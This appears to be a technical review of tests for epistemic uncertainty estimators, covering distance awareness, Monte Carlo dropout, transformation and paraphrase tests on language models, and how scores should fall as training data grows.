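Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the result to ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and similar methods. They prove that as a single input feature is scaled, the maximum probability, the variance of the class probabilities, the predictive entropy and the mutual information all converge to fixed values. These values need not be low. In the table above, the mutual information converges to 0 for one ensemble and to ln 2 for the other. The proof assumes that every logit of every member keeps responding to every feature in the final region. This assumption can fail along decision boundaries parallel to an axis. In one of their examples, about 6.3% of the plotted points violated it.

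In regression, the same geometry makes an ensemble of ReLU networks pass the doubling test for large inputs. Each member's output is eventually linear along the line, so the differences between members grow in proportion to the input's size and the variance grows with its square. The architecture causes this growth whatever the members have learned, so passing the test is weak evidence that the score reflects missing knowledge.

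Hein and colleagues propose changing this behaviour by training the network to give equal class probabilities on noise images. Training only on sampled noise images left confident predictions near them, so their stronger method also searches around each image for the point where the network is most confident and trains on that point. They also prove that a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near stored points, predicts almost equal probabilities far from those points. Almost equal probabilities avoid high confidence but do not by themselves produce a high epistemic score.

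*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced another remedy, SNGP, which replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. The approximation uses cosines of the network's internal features. Cosines are bounded, so the logits cannot grow without limit. Ulmer and Cinà list further candidates, including density models of the inputs, networks that output Dirichlet distributions, and Bayesian additions to existing networks.

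Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values normally lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying a photograph by 100 creates an input that the deployed system could never receive, so the tester needs other ways to move images away from the training data.

### Distance awareness

In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) call a model distance aware if some summary of its predictive distribution, such as entropy or variance, is a monotonic function of the input's distance from the training data. They define this distance as the average distance from the input to the training inputs, under a metric that suits the task. For sentences, a suitable metric would compare meanings rather than count changed words.

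Liu and colleagues justify the requirement by considering the worst case. Outside the region that supplied the training data, the labels could follow any distribution, so the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss there gives all classes equal probability. This holds for both logarithmic loss and the Brier score, which is a squared error on probabilities. A model therefore has to distinguish inputs inside the region from inputs outside it. An ordinary output layer does not, because its confidence depends on the distance from the decision boundary rather than from the data. They acknowledge that assuming the worst case is sometimes too pessimistic. For example, a classifier that has seen trucks has some basis for classifying a pickup truck.

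The definition covers total uncertainty as well as epistemic uncertainty, and total uncertainty can be high where the epistemic score is low. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) reports this for TabPFN, a transformer that predicts labels for a table from labelled rows in its context. On two synthetic datasets, TabPFN predicted equal class probabilities far from the labelled rows, so its entropy was at its maximum there. The paper's epistemic score was low there, even though high epistemic uncertainty far from the data is one of the paper's three evaluation criteria. The tester should therefore plot the epistemic score as well as the model's confidence.

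The average distance to the training inputs is also a poor way to detect gaps in the training data. Suppose there are two training inputs, at −2 and 2 on a line. The average distance is 2 at both inputs and everywhere between them, so a score that depends only on this distance cannot rise in the gap. The variance of a Gaussian process with the kernel exp(−½(x − x′)²) and noiseless labels rises from 0 at the training inputs to 0.96 halfway between them. A test for gaps should use the distance to the nearest training input, which rises from 0 at either input to 2 in the middle.

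Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman (2026), in *Draining Fictitious Knots*, expressed the nearest-point version as the percentage of sampled test inputs at which the score does not fall as the input moves directly away from the nearest stored training point. They applied this check to DAREK, an error bound for networks made of smooth piecewise polynomials, which passed at about 85% of the sampled inputs. DAREK treats each coordinate separately, so stored points at (−1, 0) and (1, 2) also produce low uncertainty at (−1, 2) and (1, 0), where there are no data. A correction that ties the score to the nearest real point raised the pass rate to between 98% and 99%.

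A constant score reaches 100% on this measure because it never falls, so the check should require a strict increase, at least close to the data. The tester should also look for failures directly, because a score can pass at most random inputs and still be close to zero at predictable places far from the data, as the result for DAREK shows.

### The NOMU desiderata

Heiss, Weissteiner and colleagues (2022), in *NOMU*, list five requirements for the epistemic uncertainty of a regression network:

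- Non-negativity: the score is never negative.
- In-sample: if the labels are noiseless, the score is zero at every training input.
- Out-of-sample: the score grows with the distance from the training inputs, including in the gaps between them.
- Metric learning: features that predict the label well have a large effect on that distance.
- Vanishing: as the number of training points tends to infinity, the score tends to zero wherever the training distribution supplies data.

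They illustrate metric learning with a network that recognises facial expressions. A new background colour may change most of the pixels, but the uncertainty should depend mainly on the eyes and the mouth. They do not require metric learning in every application, since a user sometimes knows the relevant metric in advance.

Heiss and colleagues found that deep ensembles sometimes gave bounds that were too narrow far from the data or too wide at the training points. Their own method adds a second sub-network to estimate the uncertainty. Its training loss pushes the uncertainty towards zero at the training inputs and upwards at artificial inputs spread across the input space, with a chosen maximum far from the data. Passing the out-of-sample test therefore confirms that the training worked, but not that the size of the score matches the errors the network might make.

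### The density criterion

*Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation* (Park and Blei, 2024) uses density instead of distance. It fits an energy function E(x) to the training inputs, modeling their density as proportional to exp(−E(x)), so likely inputs have low energy. Its criterion requires the variance score to be proportional to E(x) at every input.

Bayesian linear regression satisfies the criterion exactly with a Gaussian energy function. In the reference model, the energy is E(a, b) = (n/2)(a²/(1 + n) + b²), which is n/2 times the variance score. With n = 9, it is 0.45 at (1, 0) and 4.5 at (0, 1).

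This energy function describes a Gaussian centred at the origin, although all nine training inputs lie at (1, 0). A model can therefore satisfy the criterion and still have its lowest uncertainty where there are no data. If half the training inputs were at (−1, 0) and half at (1, 0), Bayesian linear regression would have a variance of 0 in the middle of the gap. For neural networks, Park and Blei apply the criterion to the internal features at each layer, which allows more complicated shapes. On a small regression problem with no data around the origin, their method gave high uncertainty there, while the other methods they tested gave flat or collapsed uncertainty.

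### Two exact models with different answers

A correct score can fall as the input moves away from the data. The table compares the reference model with a Gaussian process with the RBF kernel, exp(−½‖x − x′‖²). Both models receive nine labels at (1, 0) with a noise variance of 1, and both models' variances are exact.

| Input | Distance from the data | Reference model | RBF Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
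| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.669 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.669 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.1 | 0.669 |
| (4, 0) | 3 | 1.6 | 1.000 |
| (8, 0) | 7 | 6.4 | 1.000 |

Moving from (1, 0) to the origin lowers the reference model's score from 0.1 to 0, because w₁a + w₂b is zero there for any weights. Three inputs lie at distance 1 from the data, but their scores are 0, 0.4 and 1.1. The input (1, 1) has the highest score because it is the only one of the three where the model's output depends on w₂. *JUCAL* makes the similar, informal point that an input that continues a trend in the training data should usually have less epistemic uncertainty than an equally distant input in a perpendicular direction.

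The RBF Gaussian process has a stationary kernel, meaning the covariance between two inputs depends only on their difference. When all the data are at one point, the score depends only on the distance from that point. It rises with distance and levels off at the prior variance of 1, so doubling the input from (4, 0) to (8, 0) leaves it unchanged to three decimal places. The same step multiplies the reference model's score by four. A test that requires fourfold growth will reject a correct stationary Gaussian process. The appropriate test checks that the variance never falls as the input moves away from this single cluster and that it approaches the chosen prior variance.

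The two models differ because they make different assumptions about how the labels at one input relate to the labels at another. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that the same training data can determine the answer to a query under one set of constraints but leave it open under another. For example, two noiseless points determine a straight line, so someone who knows the function is linear has no epistemic uncertainty even a million units away. Distance from the data is evidence of epistemic uncertainty only under assumptions that limit how far the model can extrapolate.

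### Monte Carlo dropout in gaps and beyond the data

For smooth functions with no known formula, most people would expect uncertainty to rise in a wide gap between training inputs. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this on three estimators: Monte Carlo dropout, a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel and a Bayesian neural network. They generated data from a sine wave plus a random quadratic function, with inputs between −1.3 and 1.3, and removed all training inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. They used 15, 50 or 150 training points and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.2.

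The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network gave wider intervals in the gap and outside the training range. The dropout intervals had roughly the same width everywhere, regardless of the number of points. In a two-dimensional version with a circular hole in the data, the variance of the Gaussian process rose inside the hole. Dropout again gave a constant variance, although its errors there were large. The researchers trained the dropout network on 10,000 points and the Gaussian process on 500 so that both would fit the training data about equally well.

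A linear example shows how dropout can fail. Suppose a model with two weights has learned w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, because the data did not constrain w₂ and a penalty on large weights shrank it. Dropout removes each input coordinate with probability 0.15 and divides the remaining ones by 0.85. The variance of the prediction at input (a, b) is 0.176(w₁²a² + w₂²b²), which is 0.176 at (1, 0) and 0 at (0, 1). The exact values in the reference model are 0.1 and 1, so dropout ranks the two inputs in the wrong order. It still passes the doubling test at (1, 0). The networks in the experiment applied dropout to hidden units rather than to inputs, but their spread also depends on the learned weights and not directly on how much data lies nearby.

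When Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks trained from different random starts, the intervals widened in the gap and outside the data, because the networks differed most there. That procedure is an ensemble, so it requires training several networks. The researchers used one dropout rate and small networks, and they say that further experiments are needed before anyone can fully reject the dropout method. But Heiss and colleagues had also found that dropout bounds form a tube of nearly constant width and do not narrow at the training points.

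### Gaps and edges in real data

With real data, the tester can create an unfamiliar region by withholding examples. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) sorts the rows of a dataset by their Mahalanobis distance from the centre, which accounts for the spread and correlation of the features, and divides them into five shells of equal size. It then compares a training set that covers all the shells equally with one that omits the outermost shell. Both sets have the same number of rows, so the total amount of data cannot explain a difference in the scores. The epistemic score should rise in the omitted shell, while the aleatoric uncertainty should stay the same because the noise at an input does not depend on where the training data lie.

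An uncertainty score can respond differently to a group withheld from the middle of the data than to one withheld from the edge. *SPARC* (2026), a system for choosing materials experiments, divides the average predictive standard deviation on a withheld group by the average on familiar data. With groups defined by cobalt content, this ratio was 2.19 and 1.41 at the two ends of the range but 0.98 for one interior group. With groups defined by the main direction of variation in the data, it was 3.23 and 1.26 at the ends and 0.78 for one interior group.

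A ratio below 1 is not necessarily an error, since a model may interpolate well between groups on either side. The standard deviations in *SPARC* already include a factor that increases with distance from the data, so the higher ratios at the ends partly confirm that this factor works as intended. To check the underlying predictor, a tester should repeat the calculation without the factor.

### Normalisation and feature collapse

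A score can also stay flat because an earlier part of the system removes the change in the input before the uncertainty is computed. Some networks begin by subtracting the mean of an input's features and dividing by their standard deviation. Doubling the input doubles both quantities, so the result is identical and a score ratio of 1 is correct. Batch normalisation doesn't cancel the doubling in this way, because at prediction time it uses fixed averages from training. The tester should also check whether the data pipeline rescales or clips inputs, since either step may make the original and scaled inputs identical before they reach the network.

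Feature collapse is a similar failure that arises through learning. Postels and colleagues describe how a network discards information that its training task does not need, so that unfamiliar inputs receive the same internal features as familiar ones. In the reference model, the second coordinate is 0 in every training example, so a network could ignore it without losing accuracy. It would then represent (1, 1) and (1, 0) identically. Even an exact Gaussian process on top of those features would give both inputs the same score, although the reference model's exact values are 1.1 and 0.1. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, 2023) gives an example with the image networks LeNet and VGG, where the density of the features did not separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

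SNGP uses spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input and is meant to prevent collapse. Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately and together on two crescent-shaped clusters. Spectral normalisation with an ordinary output layer still gave high confidence far from the data. A Gaussian process layer without spectral normalisation gave high confidence on some unfamiliar inputs because their features had collapsed. Using both gave low confidence away from the clusters.

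The theoretical guarantee is loose for deep networks. Each residual block adds a learned correction to its own input. If this correction can stretch distances by at most a factor c < 1, then L blocks change the distance between two inputs by a factor between (1 − c)ᴸ and (1 + c)ᴸ. With ten blocks and c = 0.5, distances may shrink by a factor of about 1,000 or grow by a factor of about 58. The result also assumes that the features have as many dimensions as the input. Most networks reduce the number of dimensions, which Liu and colleagues say makes it impossible to preserve distances exactly.

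Preserving distance can also be harmful if the distance is the wrong one. Postels and colleagues note that these methods usually preserve the Euclidean distance between inputs, which may mean little for images and can make a model too sensitive to irrelevant changes. Such sensitivity conflicts with the metric-learning requirement of Heiss and colleagues, under which a large change in background colour should barely affect a score for facial expressions.

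To find why a score is flat, the tester can record at each step the distance between the moved input's features and those of its nearest training example. If this distance stops growing while the input keeps moving, the cause is normalisation or feature collapse. If the distance keeps growing but the score stays flat, the tester should examine the output layer, where saturated probabilities or a stationary kernel at its prior variance would also keep the score flat.

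## Checking the response to transformations with a known effect

Besides moving an input away from the training data, a tester can rotate it, reword it, blur it or measure it in other units. The expected score depends on whether the training data change too and on whether the change affects the input's meaning. This gives three tests that are easy to confuse:

- A joint test applies the same change to the training inputs and the query, then retrains the estimator. The score should stay the same.
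- A meaning-preserving test changes only the query, in a way that leaves the question and the evidence intact. The score should again stay the same.
- A degradation test makes only the query worse, in steps. The score should climb.

### Rotating the data and the query

The table shows the exact variance after a rotation about the origin. Both models start with nine labels at (1, 0), a noise variance of 1 and a query at (1, 0).

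| Angle | Data and query rotated, either model | Only the query rotated, reference model | Only the query rotated, RBF Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 45° | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.499 |
| 90° | 0.1 | 1 | 0.878 |
| 180° | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.984 |

Both models pass the joint test because their priors treat all directions alike. When only the query rotates by an angle φ, the reference model's score is 0.1 + 0.9 sin²φ. This rotation changes the query's meaning, because at 90° the expected label is w₂ instead of w₁, and the data contain no information about w₂. A tester who assumed the rotation preserved the meaning would expect 0.1 at every angle and would reject an exact calculation. At 180° the reference model's score returns to 0.1, because a linear function takes opposite values at opposite inputs. The RBF Gaussian process does not have this constraint, so its score keeps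 rising past 90°.

A joint test of a trained network has to be looser because retraining with a new random seed changes the score by itself, so the tester should compare averages over several seeds. The tester also has to choose a transformation that doesn't conflict with the architecture's assumptions. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way makes no difference to a fully connected network whose starting weights all come from one normal distribution. It does affect a convolutional network, whose design relies on neighbouring pixels being related, so a change in that network's score is not an error.

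### Changing the units of a feature

Suppose the first feature of the reference model is a length, and the tester switches from centimetres to millimetres. The training inputs and the query all change from (1, 0) to (10, 0), although the objects are the same. The exact variance rises from 0.1 to 100/(1 + 900), or 0.111.

Exact inference fails this joint test because the tester holds the prior fixed. A prior variance of 1 for w₁ now describes the effect of one millimetre, which is equivalent to a variance of 100 in the original units. If the tester also reduces the prior variance to 0.01, the score returns to 0.1.

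As before, the prior matters most where there are no data. If the second feature changes from centimetres to millimetres, the query (0, 1) becomes (0, 10), and its score rises from 1 to 100. For any invertible matrix T applied to all inputs, the score at the original query x becomes

xᵀ((TᵀT)⁻¹ + A)⁻¹x,

where A is the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the original training inputs. The original formula has the identity matrix in place of (TᵀT)⁻¹. The two are equal for rotations and reflections, but not for changes of units.

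Many data pipelines avoid this problem by dividing each feature by its standard deviation in the training set. A change-of-units test can then catch code that omits this step or computes a separate standard deviation for the queries. The training inputs in the reference model have a standard deviation of zero, so the tester needs different training inputs that vary.

*SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score designed to stay the same under a similar change inside a network, the rescaling of a channel. Small predictors use one layer's activations to estimate the mean μ and scale σ of each activation a in the next layer, and the score averages the squares of (a − μ)/σ. If a channel is multiplied by 10 and its predictor is adjusted to match, a, μ and σ are all multiplied by 10, so the ratio stays the same. The full negative log-likelihood also contains ln σ, so code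 that returned the full likelihood by mistake would add ln 10, or about 2.303, for that channel and fail the test.

### Which kind of uncertainty should rise

Before running a degradation test, the tester has to decide which kind of uncertainty the change creates. Blur can remove the information that distinguishes a handwritten 3 from an 8. More training cannot recover it, so the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. An unusual rotation keeps nearly all the information but produces an image unlike the training examples, so the uncertainty is epistemic.

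*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman in which two classes overlap when the model receives one feature but may become separable when a second is added. Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic therefore depends on which inputs the model receives. Blur does the reverse by removing a feature that separated the classes.

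Retraining on transformed examples can settle doubtful cases. Let θ be the probability of the positive class for one kind of transformed image, with a uniform prior from 0 to 1. The table gives the variance of θ, which is the epistemic part, and the average of θ(1 − θ), which is the aleatoric part.

| Labels for transformed images | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.083 | 0.167 |
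| 98 blurred images, half in each class | 0.002 | 0.248 |
| 98 rotated images, all in one class | 0.0001 | 0.010 |

Without transformed examples, the exact scores are the same for the blurred and rotated images. The labels then show that only the blur had hidden the class.

Many corruptions both remove information about the class and make the image less like the training data. Heavy camera noise, for example, hides detail and adds textures that clean photographs lack. An epistemic score should therefore rise on noisy images if the network was trained only on clean ones, but stay fairly low if the training set included plenty of similar noise. A completely grey image contains no information about its class, so a network that has learned to predict the class frequencies for such images should have high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty.

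### Rotated digits and corruption ladders

Rotating digits is an early form of the degradation test. In their 2016 paper on Monte Carlo dropout, Gal and Ghahramani rotated an image of the digit 1 in steps and plotted the spread of the network's outputs. Uncertainty should not always rise steadily over the whole range of angles, because a 6 rotated by 180° is a 9, and many 0s and 8s look almost the same upside down.

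Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced a photographic version, ImageNet-C, in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. They built it to measure classification accuracy, but Ovadia and colleagues used similar graded corruptions the same year to compare uncertainty methods. Those comparisons relied largely on the accuracy and calibration of the predictions, so they did not isolate epistemic uncertainty.

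The same limitation applies to the corruption tests of Lamaakal and colleagues, who checked whether their score signalled drops in accuracy on corrupted images and sounds. Accuracy can drop because information is missing or because the input is unfamiliar, and a score meant to signal such drops should react to both. To test an epistemic score, the tester should run each series of increasingly severe corruptions twice, first with a network trained on clean images and then with one whose training set includes the corruption. The score should rise less steeply in the second run.

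The second run also detects a useless score that only measures how blurred an image is. Such a score rises at every step of every blur ladder but doesn't change after retraining. Conversely, a correct score can fail a ladder, because some corruptions lower the uncertainty it measures. In the reference model, fading the query from (1, 0) towards the origin lowers the exact variance, as moving the input there did.

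### Changed prompts and the ranking of answers

Language models lend themselves to meaning-preserving tests, since many different prompts ask for the same answer. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, examined 19 uncertainty methods on two models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and ran every experiment five times. They changed the prompts in three ways:

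- Chat history: they put three earlier questions and answers before the query, either of the same type or from a different domain.
- Typos: they replaced, swapped, deleted or inserted one character at random, and repeated the test with two such errors.
- Adversarial prompts: they told the model to answer confidently and without hesitation. For GPT-4o-mini, they ran a 15-round automated search for the wording that most reduced the performance of three of the methods.

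Chat history and typos did little harm to most methods. The main exception was a score computed from the model's attention patterns, which performed worse with chat history. Earlier questions similar to the current one improved probability-based methods on GSM8K with GPT-4o-mini. The adversarial prompts reduced performance on several datasets, particularly for probability-based methods with GPT-4o-mini. Methods that compare several sampled answers were less affected.

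These results show how well the scores ranked answers, not whether the scores stayed the same. Ranking was measured by the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if rejecting the most uncertain answers first removes all the wrong answers before any correct ones, and 0 if it works no better than rejecting at random. The best single method achieved a ratio between 0.69 and 0.78, depending on the model and dataset.

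Suppose three answers have uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, and adding chat history changes these to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The order is the same, so the ratio does not change if the same answers are correct. But a system that abstains above 0.3 would reject one answer without the chat history and all three with it. A meaning-preserving test should therefore also report how much each score changed on questions where the model's answer stayed the same.

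### Paraphrase tests

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measured this change for ten confidence methods on 11 language models. They kept each question fixed, worded the instruction in ten ways and computed the standard deviation of the confidence over the wordings that led to equivalent answers. On two of their four datasets, SciQ and PopQA, the average standard deviation was between 0.01 and 0.11 for every method. A confidence score estimates the probability that an answer is correct, so it reflects both kinds of uncertainty.

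A constant score would do even better, so Xia and colleagues also measured how much more the confidence differed between answers with different meanings than between equivalent answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, this gap was at most 0.25 on the same two datasets. It was 0.00 for a method that uses the model's internal state at the end of the question, before the answer begins.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found the same problem with 1,500 facts, each phrased in two ways. Two confidence scores, one stated by the model in words and one computed from its probability of judging an answer true, changed by only about 0.025 between phrasings. Both were close to certainty for almost every question, so they had little room to change. A third score, the share of 16 sampled answers that agree, covered the whole range and changed by 0.163.

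Part of that change must be sampling noise. If the most common answer has a true probability of 0.8, its frequency will differ by about 0.11 on average between two sets of 16 samples from the same phrasing. Matta and colleagues argue that noise is not the cause, because prompt sensitivity rose from 0.438 to 0.508 when the number of samples grew from 4 to 16 in a test on six models. A more direct control would be to run each phrasing twice and compare the change between phrasings with the change between runs of the same phrasing.

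In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) paired harmless changes with changes to the evidence. His method converts a language model's probabilities for set phrases into probabilities for three possible states. He compared these with exact values in simulated cases, running 24 cases twice on each of two models. Paraphrasing kept the estimate within a preset margin in 93.8% of runs on one model and 100% on the other. Putting the evidence before the definitions of the states, without changing the information, lowered these shares to 70.8% and 81.3%.

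In a smaller test with 12 cases per model, Dixon replaced one piece of evidence with a contradictory one. The estimates moved in the correct direction in 95.8% and 100% of runs. The paraphrase and contradiction tests both check the estimated probabilities as a whole, so a tester would have to compute an epistemic score separately to check it.

*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) compares rewording both the calibration examples and the test questions with rewording only the test questions. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and uses labelled calibration examples to make the set contain the correct one with a chosen frequency, here 90%. One of the paper's comparison methods averages the model's probabilities over several paraphrases. On general-knowledge questions with six options, its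 sets contained the correct answer 90.4% of the time with the original wording, 89.8% when the researchers reworded all the data, and 84.8% when they reworded only the test questions.

The joint change preserved the frequency of correct sets, but the average set grew from 2.48 to 2.65 answers. A tester has to compare scores question by question to check that each one stays the same.

### Repeating a candidate answer

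*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi Yadkori et al., 2024) uses a prompt change that should have a large effect only when epistemic uncertainty is high. The method repeats a candidate answer in the prompt and measures how much that answer's probability rises. If the model has learned the correct answer, repeating a wrong one should have little effect on the wrong answer's probability.

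An idealised Bayesian learner shows why this works. Let θ be the candidate's unknown probability, and suppose the learner treats its appearance in the prompt as one independent observation. The predicted probability of the candidate then rises from E[θ] to E[θ²]/E[θ], an increase of

Var(θ)/E[θ].

The prediction increases by the variance score divided by the mean. If θ is known to be 0.5, the prediction stays at 0.5. If θ is uniform from 0 to 1, it rises from 0.5 to 0.667, and if θ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, it rises from 0.5 to 0.82. The test can therefore distinguish a question with two equally good answers from one whose answer the model has not learned.

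Language models do not necessarily treat repeated text as independent observations. They may copy a phrase because it occurs often in the prompt, raising its probability even when they have learned the correct answer. A useful control is to repeat an equally wrong answer to a question that the model reliably gets right. Any rise in the probability of that wrong answer measures copying rather than missing knowledge.

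### Scores computed from transformed copies

Some estimators compute the score from transformed copies of the input, so testing them with meaning-preserving transformations can be circular. In *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression*, Mi, Wang and colleagues (2019) run rotated and flipped copies of an image through a trained network, undo each transformation on the output and use the variance at each pixel as the score. For a network that sharpens low-resolution images, they use up to eight copies, made from the four right-angle rotations with and without a flip.

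Rotating the original image by 90° produces the same eight copies in a different order, so the map of scores rotates with the image and its values do not change. The estimator therefore passes this test exactly, even if the network's weights are random. For a network that estimates depth, Mi and colleagues left out the 90° rotations because the orientation of a scene is a strong clue to depth. That leaves two copies, the original and its mirror image, so the estimator would likewise pass a flip test whatever the network's weights.

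Copies can also agree on a wrong answer. Mi and colleagues prove that a prediction from a randomly transformed copy misses the truth by at least t with probability at most V/(t − C)², where V is the variance of the predictions, C is the error of their average, and t > C. They use V alone as the score because C is unknown. If all copies give the same value, the score is 0 even if that value is wrong by 5.

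Hu (2026), in *Invariant Transformation and Resampling based Epistemic-Uncertainty Reduction*, measured how much error such copies share, using a network that decodes radio signals from several antennas. Reversing the sign of both the received signal and the channel matrix gives an equivalent problem, and the network got 5.7% of the symbols wrong either way. Combining the two outputs reduced this to 5.1%. The errors of the two outputs each had a variance of 0.385, and their correlation was 0.71, so the expected sample variance between the outputs is 0.385 × (1 − 0.71), or 0.112. A score based on disagreement between the outputs cannot detect the remaining 0.273, which is error they share and includes the effect of noise in the signal.

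Paraphrases differ from rotations in that rewording a reworded question can produce sentences that rewording the original would not. Averaging over paraphrases therefore does not guarantee a stable result. Xin and colleagues counted how many answers entered or left the prediction set when they reworded a question. Averaging the model's raw probabilities over six versions increased this number from 0.356 to 0.579 per question, but averaging probabilities from a small classifier trained on the model's internal states reduced it from 0.203 to 0.171.

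For these estimators, the tester should choose a transformation that the score does not already use, such as typos for a score built from paraphrases. The test should also include a change that should alter the score. Xia and colleagues left out methods based on agreement between sampled answers because their own measures also compare several samples. They point out that such a method can give two contradictory answers the same confidence if both appear equally often among the samples.

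## Checking the response to more training data

In the next test, the tester trains the estimator on a small subset of the data, then on larger subsets that each contain the previous one, and records the score at the same queries each time. The score should fall only at queries about which the added labels carry information, although a falling curve is the expected result in many papers. The tester should therefore report results for queries inside and outside the training support separately.

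### Nested subsets in the reference model

The table gives the exact variance in the reference model.

| Training labels | Score at (1, 0) | Score at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 at (1, 0) | 0.1 | 1 |
| 99 at (1, 0) | 0.01 | 1 |
| 99 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1) | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The score at (0, 1) should stay flat while all the labels come from (1, 0), but a single label at (0, 1) halves it. Adding that label is a useful second step in the test because it shows whether a flat score can still respond to relevant data.

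Averaging over all queries hides the difference. If half the queries are at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), the exact average falls only from 0.55 to 0.505. The useless score 1/(1 + n) falls from 0.1 to 0.01, so it looks much more responsive.

The subsets should be nested because a larger subset drawn independently may lack examples relevant to a query that the smaller one contained. The tester should also repeat the whole series with different random seeds, especially for ensembles. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10, the uncertainty due to resampling the training data was on average only 11% of the uncertainty due to randomness in training. An ensemble's curve may therefore mostly show how the randomness of training changes with the size of the dataset.

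### The data principle and its proof

*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024) states the expectation as a formal principle. If the training set D₁ is a subset of D₂, the score at any input should be no higher after training on D₂ than after training on D₁. The paper justifies this with an example from active learning, in which a system chooses which inputs people should label. If the system decides an input is not worth labelling, it should not reverse that decision after training on more data.

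Exact Bayesian inference can violate this principle. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.1 or 0.9, and both values are equally likely at first. The mutual information score for the next flip is 0.368 nats. After one head, 0.9 is nine times as likely as 0.1, and the score falls to 0.146. A second head lowers it to 0.021. If the second flip is a tail instead, the two values become equally likely again and the score returns to 0.368.

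Fellaji and colleagues acknowledge that particular observations can raise the score, and prove that it does not rise on average. Let Θ be the model's unknown parameters, Y the label at the query and Y′ a new training label, with all quantities conditional on the existing data. I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, and I(A; B | C) is its average value once C is known. The chain rule gives two expressions for the information that Θ and Y′ together carry about Y:

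I(Y; Θ) + I(Y; Y′ | Θ) = I(Y; Y′) + I(Y; Θ | Y′).

Rearranging gives

I(Y; Θ) − I(Y; Θ | Y′) = I(Y; Y′) − I(Y; Y′ | Θ).

The left side is the average fall in the score. If the labels are independent given Θ, the last term is zero and the average fall equals I(Y; Y′), which cannot be negative.

The proof also shows that the fall should equal the information that the new label gives about the query's label. In the reference model with nine labels, one more label at (1, 0) lowers the mutual information score there by 0.0041 nats and leaves the score at (0, 1) unchanged. The variance score does not rise on average either, by the law of total variance.

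The theorem averages over labels drawn from the learner's own predictive distribution. After one head, the score is 0.146. A second head would lower it to 0.021, and a tail would raise it to 0.368. The learner's predicted probability of a second head is 0.82, so the average score after the second flip is 0.82 × 0.021 + 0.18 × 0.368, or 0.083. But if the true probability of heads is 0.1, the average score rises to 0.333. An exact test of the theorem therefore requires drawing a new true parameter from the prior for each repetition.

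### Experiments on the size of the training set

Researchers already expected epistemic uncertainty to fall with more training data when Kendall and Gal tested this with Monte Carlo dropout in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017). They trained networks to estimate depth from photographs, using a quarter, half or all of the Make3D dataset. As the training set grew, the average epistemic variance on test images from the same dataset fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed between 0.485 and 0.521.

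On unrelated indoor photographs, the depth network's epistemic variance fell from 15.0 to 4.87 when the training set grew from a quarter of Make3D to all of it. The variance of a network that labels objects in road scenes rose slightly on the indoor images, from 0.0109 to 0.0118, when its training set grew by the same factor. Neither result is clearly wrong, because nobody knows how much the extra training images should reduce uncertainty about indoor scenes.

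Some later studies measured total uncertainty instead. In *Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings*, Valdenegro-Toro (2021) trained several methods on 1 to 5,000 images per class. Every method became more confident as the training set grew, which Valdenegro-Toro takes as a sign of good epistemic estimates. But he measured confidence by the entropy and highest probability of the predictions, and an ordinary network also becomes more confident by these measures as it learns to classify. The introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists a fall with more training data as an expected property of epistemic uncertainty, but illustrates it with predictive entropy.

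Fellaji and colleagues measured mutual information directly. They trained small fully connected networks on nested subsets of the training data, from 0.5% to the full set, and averaged the mutual information over the test images. The table shows how often this average fell from one subset to the next larger one.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100% | 91.67% | 76.67% |
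| Monte Carlo dropout with label smoothing | 78.33% | 55% | 38.33% |
| Evidential network | 91.67% | 88.33% | 91.67% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 100% | 88.33% | 41.67% |
| Conflictual ensemble | 100% | 96.67% | 98.33% |

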